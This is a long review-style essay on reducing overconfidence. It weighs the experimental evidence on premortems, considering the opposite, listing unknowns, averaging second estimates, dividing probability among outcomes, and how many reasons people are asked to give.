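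How a premortem affects confidence also depends on the reasons people give for failure. Bad luck can ruin a careful prediction as easily as a careless one, so someone who becomes less confident because a star player might get hurt has reason to lower her confidence by about the same amount on every prediction. If she admits that she picked her home team without looking at its recent results, she has reason to doubt that prediction in particular. A premortem that mostly turns up bad luck can therefore make people less confident without telling them much about where their judgment is weak.

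After giving their reasons, participants could act on them, for example by doing more research or changing the prediction. People who had done a premortem were no more likely to do so than the others. They had given more outside reasons, such as bad luck, which people can't act on. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because the people who had imagined success gave fewer outside reasons and were no more likely to act. Perhaps few people bother to revise a fantasy football pick, whatever they have imagined.

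Results were different in Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford (2017), where 187 undergraduates in six classes held premortems in their project teams. According to Dickinson's summary, team members became better at seeing one another's point of view, the gain lasted all semester, and the teams took steps to improve their results. The students had months to act and teammates who had heard the reasons for possible failure, while Gandhi and colleagues' participants had a few minutes alone in front of a screen. This difference seems likely to explain much of the gap. If so, the 2021 findings apply best to people who do a premortem by themselves.

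Teams can have this problem too. A department can blame the supplier or another department as easily as a basketball fan can blame an injury. McDermott's extra question, about what each person can do, is meant to counter this, as is having a leader start with one of their own decisions, as the charity's director did. Nobody seems to have tested either method.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), in *Academy of Management Proceedings*, is the later version of the work, and no full journal article seems to have followed it. The flu-plan experiment also appeared as a conference paper, which the method's inventor co-wrote. Veinott, his co-author in 2010, also co-wrote the 2020 poster, and the cadet and game-development studies come from the same university. This doesn't make the results wrong, but the group that has worked most on the method has mostly looked for benefits, and other researchers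 found the best-known side effect when they looked for one.

### Lower confidence or better judgment

It is fairly safe to say that premortems lower confidence, since different groups of researchers found this in students, online workers and sports fans. There is also decent evidence, mostly from Gallop and Trotman and their colleagues, that premortems give professionals a better list of risks than brainstorming does. It is less clear whether the lower confidence is more accurate, because the researchers rarely compared people's confidence with what happened.

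Two of the experiments could not show whether premortems made students' confidence more accurate. No one knows how often the students' flu plan would have worked, so no one can say whether they were too confident at the start. In the password email experiment, students may have been underconfident, because changing a password within five days is easy and people tend to underestimate themselves on easy tasks. If nearly everyone would have done it in time, students who became more doubtful after the premortem became less accurate. Keysor and colleagues' result counts as an improvement only if confidence was too high to begin with.

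Gandhi and colleagues seem aware of this, since in their overview they put "over" in brackets when they write that the premortem mitigates "(over)confidence". They compare average confidence between groups but don't report how each person's confidence compares with their results.

Koellinger and Treffers compared people's confidence with their actual performance in an experiment on good moods rather than premortems. Participants answered general-knowledge questions and estimated their own scores, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates. Those in a normal mood were well calibrated. An unexpected gift made people overconfident, unless the researchers first had them think about why they felt cheerful and whether it had anything to do with the quiz. Because the researchers knew the true scores, they could tell that this reflection made people's estimates accurate again. If they had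 measured only the fall in confidence, they could not have known whether reflection had corrected the overconfidence or made people underconfident.

Nobody has compared the premortem with quicker ways to reduce overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. A premortem for a large project takes half a day and produces a list of risks, which a two-minute lesson can't do. But an organisation that only wants less overconfident estimates might get them much faster.

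*Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023) tested an "event preview", in which a team discusses before starting what it expects, what result it wants, what could help or get in the way, and what it will do. The experiment gave 119 teams of three a fixed time to solve as many puzzles as they could, some after a preview and some without one. Unlike most premortem studies, it scored the teams' results. The findings suggest that the preview improves performance and communication. Schollaert and colleagues consider the premortem too concerned with avoiding failure, but they did not include a premortem group. Teams without a preview did no other exercise, so any structured conversation before the puzzles might have helped.

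No new controlled trial of the premortem itself seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. Such a trial would not be hard to design. Participants could make 20 sports predictions, state a probability for each, do a premortem on each and then state the probabilities again. A control group would think about each prediction for the same length of time. After the games, researchers could check whether confidence had fallen more on the predictions that turned out wrong. They could also separate reasons that named a flaw in the prediction from reasons that blamed luck, and check whether only the first kind went with a useful drop in confidence.

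## Asking people for reasons against their own judgment

In most premortem experiments, nobody knew whether the plan would have worked. Psychologists who study considering the opposite started with quiz questions, which have right answers, so they could compare people's confidence with how often they were right.

### The quiz experiments

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people who lean towards an answer mostly look for support for it and pass over whatever speaks against it. If so, writing down both sides should make their confidence more realistic. They gave 73 paid volunteers questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers simply chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. For ten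 more, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated its strength from 1 to 7, which took about three minutes per question. Someone who leaned towards Rome might have filled in the table like this, with the ratings in brackets:

| | Ancient India | Ancient Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for | I know little about India, so I could easily have missed them (2) | I vaguely remember a painting of Roman soldiers and Sabine women (5) |
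| Reasons against | I have never seen the name in anything about India (3) | The soldiers were carrying the women off, so the Sabines may have been foreigners (3) |

People's confidence was much closer to their accuracy when they filled in the table. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated at 90% or more.

Filling in the table involves several tasks, so the researchers ran a second experiment to find out which of them helped. Two hundred new volunteers answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For 30 more, they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then gave the probability that they were right. One group wrote the best reason supporting their choice, another wrote the best reason contradicting it, and a third wrote one of each. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of it. Writing a contradicting reason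 improved calibration significantly. Writing one of each gave a slight improvement that may have been due to chance.

The gain was modest. Across all three groups, Murphy's penalty for miscalibration averaged about 0.015 on the ordinary questions and 0.011 on the questions where people wrote reasons, so the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 12 percentage points to about 10.5. People who wrote only a contradicting reason must have improved more than that, but their average confidence still fell only slightly.

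Many people found it hard to argue against themselves. Eleven of the 66 volunteers asked for contradicting reasons wrote only or mostly supporting ones. Koriat and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, but the improvement was still significant with them included. In the group that wrote one reason of each kind, the contradicting reason often depended on the supporting one. Someone might write "I remember a painting" and then "but I may be misremembering it". That doubt applies to any memory and gives no reason to think the Sabines were Indian. Writing both kinds of reason takes more work than writing only a contradicting one, yet it helped less, so extra effort probably does not explain the improvement.

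### Better judgment or a lower number

Better calibration could mean that people doubted their wrong answers in particular, or only that they became less confident in all their answers. The reasons people wrote in the first experiment are some evidence for the second, more discouraging possibility. Confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) and, less strongly, with the strength of the first reason against the rejected answer (0.39). It was unrelated to the strength of the contrary reasons (0.00 and −0.02), so people who thought of a strong objection were on average as confident as people who thought of a weak one.

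Koriat and colleagues concluded that having to write contrary reasons lowers confidence in general, but that people still judge each answer by the evidence for it. If so, confidence would fall by about the same amount on every answer.

But the correlations probably understate how much the objections helped, because the volunteers in this experiment wrote their reasons before choosing. Anyone who found a very strong reason for India would usually have chosen India, and the reason would then have counted as support. Contrary reasons may be most useful when they change people's answers, which a measure of confidence does not capture. People got slightly more questions right when they wrote contrary reasons, which is some sign of this effect.

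Two of the three researchers later questioned how their instruction worked. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, observed that the few methods that reduce overconfidence may only suggest to people how to change their numbers, without improving their sense of how much they know. People asked to explain 30 times why they might be wrong can guess that the experimenter wants lower numbers. But Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's research for the US Navy, notes that people in earlier studies had ignored outright statements that others like them were overconfident, so a hint seems unlikely to change their answers much.

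The same report describes a test in which eight academics who studied confidence for a living answered 500 general-knowledge questions. On average, they were slightly less confident than they should have been, but they were no better than 12 untrained people at telling which of their answers were likely to be wrong. Reading the literature had apparently taught them only to give lower confidence ratings.

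Telling another group to be unbiased is one way to test whether people are just doing what the experimenter seems to want. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, did this in two experiments with 150 people. In one, people with strong views on capital punishment read studies of whether it deters murder. Such people usually find fault with the study that contradicts them and accept the one that agrees. The researchers told some readers to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. The other experiment concerned how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair, even though that instruction made the researchers' wishes more obvious.

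Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) had found a similar effect for hindsight bias, the tendency to think one knew all along how things would turn out. The bias shrank when people wrote down how they would have explained the opposite outcome, but not when they were warned about it or urged to try harder.

It helps readers to know which error to look for, and telling them to "be fair" doesn't identify it. Someone who thinks a study's sample was too small can ask whether it would have seemed too small if the study had found the opposite. However, Lord and colleagues measured whether people judged evidence even-handedly, not whether their confidence matched the facts.

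### Forecasts and lawsuits

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the improvement in calibration. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt's *Option fixation* (2007) cites two failed attempts: Fischhoff and MacGregor's *Subjective confidence in forecasts* (1982) and a 1992 conference paper by Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka. Fischhoff and MacGregor had people predict events of the coming month, such as election results and sports matches, and say how sure they were. People were about as overconfident in these forecasts as in answers to equally difficult questions about the past. Fischhoff had helped devise the instruction, so he is unlikely to have failed because he misunderstood it. Perceptronics describes a later experiment in which Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein asked for reasons both for and against each answer, and this did not help either. Their result is less surprising, since asking for one reason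 for and one against had done little good in 1980.

The most instructive failure involved lawyers predicting the results of their own cases, where they had a lot to lose. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), asked lawyers from 44 American states to choose a case that they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the probability of doing at least that well. The 481 lawyers who could report an outcome when phoned after their cases ended had given themselves a 64% chance on average, and 57% of them reached their goal. Lawyers with more than ten years' experience were no better calibrated than the rest. One reason may be that lawyers remember their results too favorably, since 66% said afterwards that they had achieved their goal.

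The researchers asked 212 of the lawyers for reasons why they might fall short before asking for the probability. The other 269 gave only the probability. The average estimate was 64.3% in both groups. With groups of this size, the results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about four points, so giving reasons didn't even lower estimates across the board by a useful amount. Among lawyers who put their chances below 45%, those who had given reasons were well calibrated and the others were much too pessimistic, but this was probably luck. Both sets of lawyers had put their chances at about 27%, so the difference came from how their cases turned out.

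The way the researchers formed the groups weakens the comparison. They interviewed 41% of the lawyers by phone, where the interviewer could control the order of the questions. The rest filled in a printed questionnaire at training seminars, where they could read and answer the questions in any order. For this reason, the seminar lawyers in the comparison group weren't asked for reasons at all, whereas the phone lawyers in that group gave reasons after their estimate, but the researchers pooled the phone and seminar lawyers. Seminar lawyers who were supposed to think of reasons first could also have written down the probability before the reasons. Eighteen lawyers gave no reason but stayed in the reasons group. These problems could have hidden a small effect, but probably not a large one.

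The largest group of reasons, 37.5%, concerned the facts of the case, such as weak evidence. Another 24.8% concerned judges and juries, often their unpredictability, a reason as unhelpful as the bad luck cited in Gandhi and colleagues' premortems. Only 3.2% were about the skill or preparation of either side's lawyers.

The instruction that worked for quiz questions did nothing for lawsuits, and Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues think this is because the lawyers had too much invested in their cases. In earlier experiments they cite, people became less biased after considering the weaknesses of their side in a simulated case, where winning and losing mattered less. The lawyers may also have already heard the best reasons they could lose, since a trial lawyer's opponent spends months producing them. Asking for those reasons again may be as pointless as asking quiz-takers for a supporting reason.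 Both explanations fit the results, and both suggest that the instruction works best on people who haven't yet met a serious opponent.

### Fixing on one answer

Sieck and colleagues suggest why listing reasons often fails. They think that when people read a question, one answer feels more familiar than the other. People assume for the moment that this answer is true, search their memory for facts that would explain why, and become confident if the explanation is coherent. They hardly consider the other answer. If this is right, asking for reasons against the favoured answer is awkward because people don't store their knowledge as lists of pros and cons. They may find no objection and take the difficulty as a sign that they were right, so the request would increase their confidence.

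An alternative is to make people look at the neglected answer by itself. In the first experiment, 184 students answered 30 questions about personal finance. Some chose an answer and rated their confidence in the usual way. Others saw each answer alone on the screen, imagined that it was the only one, and gave the probability that it was true. The two probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, so the researchers combined them with this formula:

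confidence in A = C(A) / (C(A) + C(B))

C(A) and C(B) are the probabilities given to the two answers. Someone who gives Rome 90% and India 30% ends up with 90/120, or 75%, for Rome.

This method reduced overconfidence, and there is some evidence that it also made students' confidence better reflect how hard the questions were. The researchers paired each correct answer with a tempting wrong answer for some students and a less tempting one for others. When students chose an answer and rated their confidence in it in the usual way, the less tempting wrong answer raised accuracy by 0.68 standard deviations but confidence by only 0.15. When they judged each answer separately, it raised accuracy by 0.66 and confidence by 0.67.

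In the second experiment, some of the 141 students rated their confidence as usual, some judged each answer separately, and some were told to assume that each answer in turn was true and type an explanation of why. Explaining the answers reduced overconfidence most and left students underconfident on some questions. This group's confidence was again the most sensitive to how plausible the wrong answer was, but the differences in sensitivity between groups were too small to rule out chance. The evidence for an informative shift therefore comes mainly from the first experiment.

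The method also may not make the person using it less confident. The researchers calculated the lower figure of 75% afterwards, and the students never gave it themselves, so a student who rated Rome at 90% may have gone home just as sure about Rome. Sieck and colleagues suggest showing people the combined figure as feedback until they can produce it themselves, but they did not try this.

Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein's work for Perceptronics supports the idea that neglecting the other answer contributes to overconfidence. They gave some people questions with one possible answer and gave others the same questions with two. Adding the second answer reduced overconfidence, even though the instructions didn't hint that people should doubt themselves.

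Assuming an answer is true and then explaining it is similar to doing a premortem. This may not be a coincidence, since Sieck worked at Klein Associates, Gary Klein's research company. In both exercises, people explain something definite, which is probably easier than looking for flaws in something they believe.

### Forecasting a firm's sales

Unlike quiz questions and lawsuits, sales forecasts are a routine part of most businesses. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, asked the owners of 6,594 American firms to predict their next three months of sales through a large payments company, whose records let the researchers check every forecast. The 18,060 forecasts collected between 2019 and 2024 were too high by about 16% on average, and only 18% came within 10% of the real figure. Owners forecasting without any help would have done slightly better by repeating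 last quarter's sales.

The researchers ran four randomised trials to find out what would improve the forecasts. One tested "contingent thinking", or considering a range of possible outcomes. In two rounds of the survey, about half the owners gave their lowest, middle and highest sales figures, with a probability for each, just before making the forecast, and the others did so just after. Across 2,480 forecasts, the order made no difference to the bias, the size of the errors or the share of accurate forecasts.

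| What the researchers did | Average optimism | Size of errors | Forecasts within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a range of outcomes first | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Gave practice on invented firms | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Offered $100 more for accuracy | Fell 1.9 points | No clear change | Rose 0.9 points |
| Had owners look up their recent sales | Fell 3.7 points | Fell about 14% | Rose 2 points |

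The trial by Bloom and colleagues shows that moving one survey question has no effect, but it hardly tests considering the opposite, because owners only had to give numbers, not reasons. Someone can type a low sales figure without thinking about what would cause it. The owners' ranges were also too narrow, since actual sales fell outside them 39% of the time, so many owners had not really considered extreme outcomes. Bloom and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that neglect of extreme outcomes is not why owners forecast badly.

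However, owners who gave wider ranges made larger errors, so they had some idea of how uncertain their sales were. They apparently could not use that knowledge to make a better forecast.

The other trials show the difference between a uniform shift and an informative one. Larger rewards led owners to spend longer on their forecasts and lowered high and low forecasts alike. Average optimism fell, but errors stayed as large as before because most of them came from individual firms' forecasts being too high or too low. Owners who looked up their recent sales raised forecasts that would have been too low and reduced those that would have been too high. The improvement was small and had vanished by the next round, but it came from a fact about the firm. This is a good argument for preferring contrary reasons that lead people to check something.

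This kind of skill transferred poorly in the practice trial. Owners predicted sales for up to ten invented firms and saw a suggested answer after each. Their errors roughly halved during the exercise, but their forecasts for their own firms did not improve.

### Training people to look for contrary evidence

Poor transfer is an old problem in calibration training. Koriat and colleagues describe a programme in which people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and learned after each session how well calibrated they had been. Almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback, and it did not carry over to questions with different content. People seem to have learned to adjust their confidence ratings for one type of question.

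Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, had more success. They gave business students in Paris an 80- to 100-minute video game about a missing neighbour. Players make decisions in situations that tend to bring out confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. After each level, the game explains the bias, gives feedback on the player's choices and sets practice problems. It teaches players to look for evidence that would prove an idea wrong.

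The students solved a business case in an ordinary class, weeks before or after they played the game. Nobody told them that the case was connected to the game. They had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race in cold weather or withdraw at a heavy cost. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and students who compare two graphs carefully can see that the engine will almost certainly fail. Of the 290 students in the analysis, 72% of those who had not yet played the game chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had. The second figure is about a fifth lower than the first, although Sellier and colleagues describe the difference as 29%.

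In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students, 1.45 on average against 2.07. They gave slightly more arguments against it, but that difference could have been chance. The game may therefore have made students less inclined to gather support for their first idea without making them better at finding objections. But the students wrote these explanations to justify a decision, so the choice may have shaped the arguments.

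The researchers did not assign students to groups at random. A student's group depended on whether the training session they had booked fell before or after the class. The 108 untrained students included 22 who had booked a session but never came. Trained students also did better on a short reasoning test. The result held when the researchers adjusted for test scores and grades, and when they looked only at students who had played within a few days of the case.

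A bigger doubt is that withdrawing was both the right answer and the cautious one, so a game that simply made people more cautious would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that students' confidence did not explain the effect, but confidence in a decision does not measure caution. A second case, in which racing looked dangerous but was in fact safe, would have settled the matter. If trained students had chosen to race at least as often as untrained students, that would have shown that the game improved their judgment.

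### Choosing how to ask

Whether people choose an answer before or after writing their reasons seems to matter less than one would expect. In the 1980 study by Koriat and colleagues, the full table worked before people chose, and a single contradicting reason worked after they chose. The researchers also had 44 volunteers write one reason for each answer before choosing, to see whether this would make the "one of each" instruction work, but it didn't. They point out that nobody can stop people from privately making up their minds first. There is a small argument for committing openly, because students who had to choose got slightly more questions right in Sieck and colleagues' first experiment, and because it is hard to consider the opposite of an answer you haven't given.

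The probability should come after the reasons. A number written down first can act as an anchor, a starting point that people adjust too little. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested value were less influenced by it, so reasons can weaken an anchor, but it is easier to avoid creating one. This order conflicts with the need for an estimate both before and after the exercise. A team with many similar judgments can avoid the conflict by asking for contrary reasons on a random half of them and comparing the two halves once the outcomes are known.

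For quick judgments, it is best to ask only for a contradicting reason. For important ones, the full table is worth the three minutes it takes, because people who have to find every reason on both sides are less likely to write a token objection. Asking for one supporting and one contradicting reason has the drawbacks of both methods, since it takes longer than asking for a contradicting reason alone and lets people follow a supporting reason with a weak qualification.

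The wording of the question probably matters too. "Suppose the answer is India. Why?" gives people something to search their memory for, which "Why might you be wrong?" does not. When there is no rival answer, the person asking can make one up. For example, a lawyer could do a small premortem by supposing that the jury has awarded the client nothing and explaining why. Other versions ask people for several alternatives or a list of what they don't know.

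The volunteers in the 1980 study were no less confident when their objections were strong, so however the request is worded, people also need to use the reason when they set their probability. One remedy would be to have them rate the objection first and then say how much it should lower their confidence. "I may be misremembering the painting" could apply to any question about history, so it might lower their confidence by only a point or two. "The soldiers were carrying the women off" is a reason to doubt this answer in particular, so it should lower their confidence more.

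## Choosing between opposites, alternatives, unknowns and second estimates

"Consider the opposite" is easy to follow when a question has only two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines came from India or Rome. The instruction is less clear for a championship with seven teams, a date that could be too early or too late, or a plan that could fail in many ways. Researchers have therefore tried other requests, such as explaining a different outcome, listing what one doesn't know, making a second estimate, or dividing probability among all the possible answers. They have also varied the number of reasons they ask for, which matters more than one might expect.

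### Another outcome, if it is believable

Explaining why an outcome might happen makes it seem more likely, even if a researcher picked the outcome arbitrarily. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) used this effect to create a bias and then looked for ways to remove it. In the spring of 1993, they gave 115 baseball fans information about the seven teams in one major league division and asked how likely the Montreal Expos were to finish first. Before answering, most of the fans imagined that the Expos had won and wrote down why. Some then did the same for another team.

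| What people explained first | Average probability that the Expos would win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

The Florida Marlins were in their first season, and new teams usually do terribly. People who explained how the Marlins might win remained almost as sure of the Expos as if they had never considered another team. Explaining how the Cardinals or the Cubs might win, which was reasonably likely, removed the bias entirely.

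Hirt and Markman think explaining a believable alternative makes people realise the result is harder to predict than they had assumed, so they start to consider other possibilities. Their best evidence is how people ranked the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. People who had explained a Cardinals or Cubs win put the Phillies second on average, although nobody had asked them to explain a Phillies win. People who had explained only the Expos, or the Expos and the Marlins, put them third.

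The second explanation doesn't have to be the opposite of the first. In another experiment, students explained why taking risks would make someone a better firefighter. Some then explained why it would make someone worse at the job, and others explained why it would make no difference. Both groups returned to the control group's view. If they had averaged their two explanations, the groups would have ended up with different views.

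In all these experiments, however, the second explanation removed a bias that the researchers had created a few minutes earlier. It brought people's estimates back to the control group's and no lower. The control group's estimate may have been too high, since 46% is a lot for a team that the group ranked no better than the Phillies. The experiments therefore don't show that explaining an alternative corrects the overconfidence people already have.

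A premortem may backfire if the team imagines an implausible cause of failure. Imagining a meteor hitting the office is like explaining a Marlins win, and the team may end up thinking that only a meteor could stop the project. A leader can avoid this by asking for the most believable cause of failure. The leader probably doesn't need to suggest the cause, because people who chose the second team for themselves did as well as any other group.

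### What you don't know

An objection counts against an answer, whereas a missing fact could count for or against it. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, most Americans did not know why Saddam Hussein was refusing to cooperate with weapons inspectors. He might have been hiding weapons, or hiding the fact that he had none. Noticing this gap adds no evidence, but it is a good reason to be less sure either way. *Known Unknowns*, by Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, uses this example and argues that people are overconfident partly because they forget about the facts they lack. Thinking about those facts should move their confidence towards the level of a pure guess, which is 50% with two possible answers and 25% with four.

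In one experiment, 254 people answered eight general-knowledge questions with four options each. One group wrote two reasons for options they had rejected. Another listed two facts they didn't know that would help them choose. The instructions gave "I don't know what a CX-5 is" as an example for a question about which of four cars has the largest engine.

| Request | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
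|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Two reasons for rejected options | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Two unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

The two requests reduced overconfidence in different ways. People who argued for a rejected option were as confident as the control group but got more questions right, probably because some noticed the other option was better and switched. People who listed unknowns became less confident. The difference between the two requests in the last column could easily be due to chance.

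In a second experiment, 250 people answered ten questions normally and ten more with one of the two requests. Listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. Arguing for the other answer cut it from 4.5 points to 3.4, and this time it did not improve accuracy. Listing unknowns lowered confidence more, but the difference in overconfidence could again be due to chance (p = 0.16). Walters and colleagues nonetheless conclude that listing unknowns works better.

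On four of the nine question topics, including calories and atomic weights, people were clearly overconfident, and listing unknowns cut their overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On the other five, including state populations and car mileage, they were well calibrated or slightly underconfident, and listing unknowns hardly changed their confidence relative to their accuracy. A uniform drop in confidence would have made them underconfident on those five topics. One possible reason for the difference is that people who know a topic well have to search harder for something they don't know, and the missing fact they find matters less.

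This is some of the best evidence that a simple instruction can make people doubt the right things, but it is not conclusive. The difference between the two sets of topics narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). It is also only a difference between topics, and someone can learn to be less sure about calories in general without getting better at telling which of their answers about calories are wrong.

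Listing unknowns also depends on knowing enough to notice them. Asking what is missing may remind an intelligence analyst to check whether Iraq has enriched uranium, but it won't help someone who has never heard that a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or something like it. Walters and colleagues therefore expect the question to help only people with some expertise. A beginner would do better to ask an expert for a list of the facts that matter and then mark the ones they don't know.

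### A second number, averaged with the first

When the answer is a number, a person can make a second estimate and average it with the first. This works when the two estimates are wrong in opposite directions. Suppose the true value is 100 and someone's first estimate is 110. If the second is 120, the average is 115, which is worse than the first estimate. If the second is 80, the average is 95, which halves the error even though 80 is twice as far from the truth as 110.

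More generally, if the first estimate is too high by *e* and the second is too low by *k* times as much, then

error of the average = e × |1 − k| / 2

This is smaller than *e* as long as *k* is less than 3. With a first estimate of 110, any second estimate between 70 and 110 brings the average closer to 100. The second estimate can be nearly three times as far off as the first and still help, provided it errs in the other direction.

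Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, adapted the instruction to consider the opposite so that people's second estimates would have different errors from their first. They told people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, work out whether those reasons made it too high or too low, and then make a new estimate. Someone who dates the first manned balloon flight to 1850 might be thinking of men in top hats. They then remember a picture of the balloon with men in powdered wigs, decide that 1850 is too late and guess 1730. The flight took place in 1783, so both guesses are more than 50 years out, but their average, 1790, is only seven years out.

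The actual gains were much smaller. In the experiment, 101 students in Basel dated 40 historical events, and their first estimates were typically off by about 130 years. For students given the instruction, averaging their two estimates reduced the error by about 4%, or roughly five years. For those who guessed again without it, averaging reduced the error by 0.3%. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's would have reduced it by 7%, so a student's own second estimate helped a little over half as much as someone else's. About a quarter of the students who followed the instruction became less accurate.

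The gain was small because people who reconsider a date usually err in the same direction again. The two estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date only 14% of the time, compared with 8% for students who just guessed again and 18% for pairs of different students. Averaging does little to correct an error that both estimates share, so it would help the business owners who forecast their sales too high only if a second look gave them a lower figure.

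White and Antonakis questioned the result in 2013. A larger experiment by Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, suggests that the effect is real but tiny. They asked 285 students 20 percentage questions, such as what share of the world's adults can read. Averaging their two estimates reduced the error by about 2% for students who had considered why their first estimate might be wrong, and not at all for those who had simply guessed again.

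One group of students in that experiment made an estimate in their heads, thought of a few reasons why it could be wrong, and only then entered their best estimate. Their first answers were wrong by 17.0 points on average, against about 18.6 for the other students. This improvement of about 8% is several times what averaging achieved, and it requires entering only one estimate. Averaging with a second estimate then reduced their error by about another 2%.

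People don't reliably average their own estimates. When the students saw both of their estimates and gave a final answer, 62% of those who had followed the instruction usually chose an answer between the two, but few averaged them. The others picked one estimate, started afresh or switched between methods, and they did no better than the average would have. It is therefore safer for whoever collects the estimates to average them.

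### Dividing probability among all the answers

Someone predicting how many points a football team will score can give a single number or divide 100% among ranges that cover every possible score, such as 0 to 6, 7 to 12 and 13 to 18. The second method seems ideal for considering alternatives, since nobody can complete it without looking at every range. In 2010, Haran, Moore and Morewedge reported that the intervals they calculated from people's percentages were wider than the intervals people gave when asked directly, and contained the truth more often.

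Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected a flaw in this comparison. People may put a few percent in every box just because the box is there, which would widen the calculated range without making them less sure of their guess. Hu and Simmons therefore measured everyone's confidence the same way, by asking how likely their prediction was to be right or nearly right. They expected to confirm that the method reduces overconfidence.

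Across ten preregistered studies with about 11,000 participants, dividing up the probability among possible outcomes usually made people more confident and never made them significantly less so. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted teams' scores. On average they thought they had a 60% chance of being within five points, but they were that close only 38% of the time. Fans who had divided up the probability put their chances about four percentage points higher than fans who had not. In two studies of basketball predictions, the increase was about five percentage points.

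Filling in the boxes shifted people's confidence almost uniformly in the wrong direction. It did not make them better at telling their good predictions from their bad ones either, since the correlation between confidence and accuracy stayed about the same.

Most people put more than half of the probability into the three ranges closest to their original guess, which could then make the guess look confirmed. Hu and Simmons also asked some people only to tick the ranges that might contain the answer. This lowered confidence slightly in one study and had no clear effect in two others. When people ticked the possible ranges and then divided the probability, their confidence went up again. The increase therefore seems to come from dividing the probability rather than from looking at the alternatives. More than 60% of the people who did both tasks gave some probability to a range they had just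 left unticked, which suggests that the suspicion about filling boxes was right.

Asking people for their best, second-best and third-best guesses also tended to raise their confidence in the best one. This is compatible with the benefit of averaging two estimates. Asking for a "second-best guess" implies that the first is still the best, while Herzog and Hertwig told people to assume that their first estimate was wrong. The studies also measured different things, confidence in one case and accuracy in the other, and averaging can make the final estimate more accurate without making people less confident in their first guess.

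The boxes are still useful to someone who needs a range, for example to set aside money for a project that may run over budget. A range calculated from the boxes is more likely to contain the real cost than one the planner states directly, whatever the planner believes. But filling them in is a poor way to make the planner doubt the estimate. These studies tested only ordinary online participants, so professional forecasters may react differently.

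### Two reasons or ten

Asking people for many objections can help less than asking for a few. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) gave 56 students a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They told some students that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had, then asked them to list either two or ten ways the losing side could have won and to estimate how likely that would have been. Students asked for two ways estimated 45% on average, while those asked for ten estimated 24%. A control group that did not know the result gave each side about an even chance.

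In a second experiment, 79 students estimated what chance they would have given the actual winner without knowing the result. The average was 58% for those who listed nothing, 54% for those asked for two ways the other side could have won, and 68% for those asked for ten. The small drop after two reasons could have been chance, but the rise after ten was not.

This happens because people consider how hard it is to find reasons as well as the reasons themselves. Suppose someone is 90% sure of catching the 9:10 train on Monday and has to give two reasons why they might miss it. The roadworks by the bridge and the ticket machine that was broken last week come to mind at once. Because these reasons were easy to find, the person assumes there are many more and lowers the estimate to 80%.

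Now the reader has to give ten reasons they might miss the train. Oversleeping and losing the keys take a little longer to think of. By the sixth reason the reader is struggling, and the seventh is a flood. The reader takes this difficulty as a sign that there are few ways to miss the train. Their estimate of the chance of catching it goes back to 90% or higher, although their list of reasons for doubt is now longer.

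Thinking of ten reasons for almost anything is hard, so it is a mistake to treat the difficulty as more than weak evidence about this particular train. The later reasons also tend to be far-fetched, so they may help no more than imagining a win by the Marlins.

Two other papers support this account. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports the same backfire in people who contracted their brow muscles while thinking about other outcomes. Frowning feels like effort but gives people no additional reasons. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have turned out differently. Asking for 12 backfired, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. This suggests that it may help to warn people that long lists are hard for everyone, although a warning might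 not work as well as a conclusion they reach themselves.

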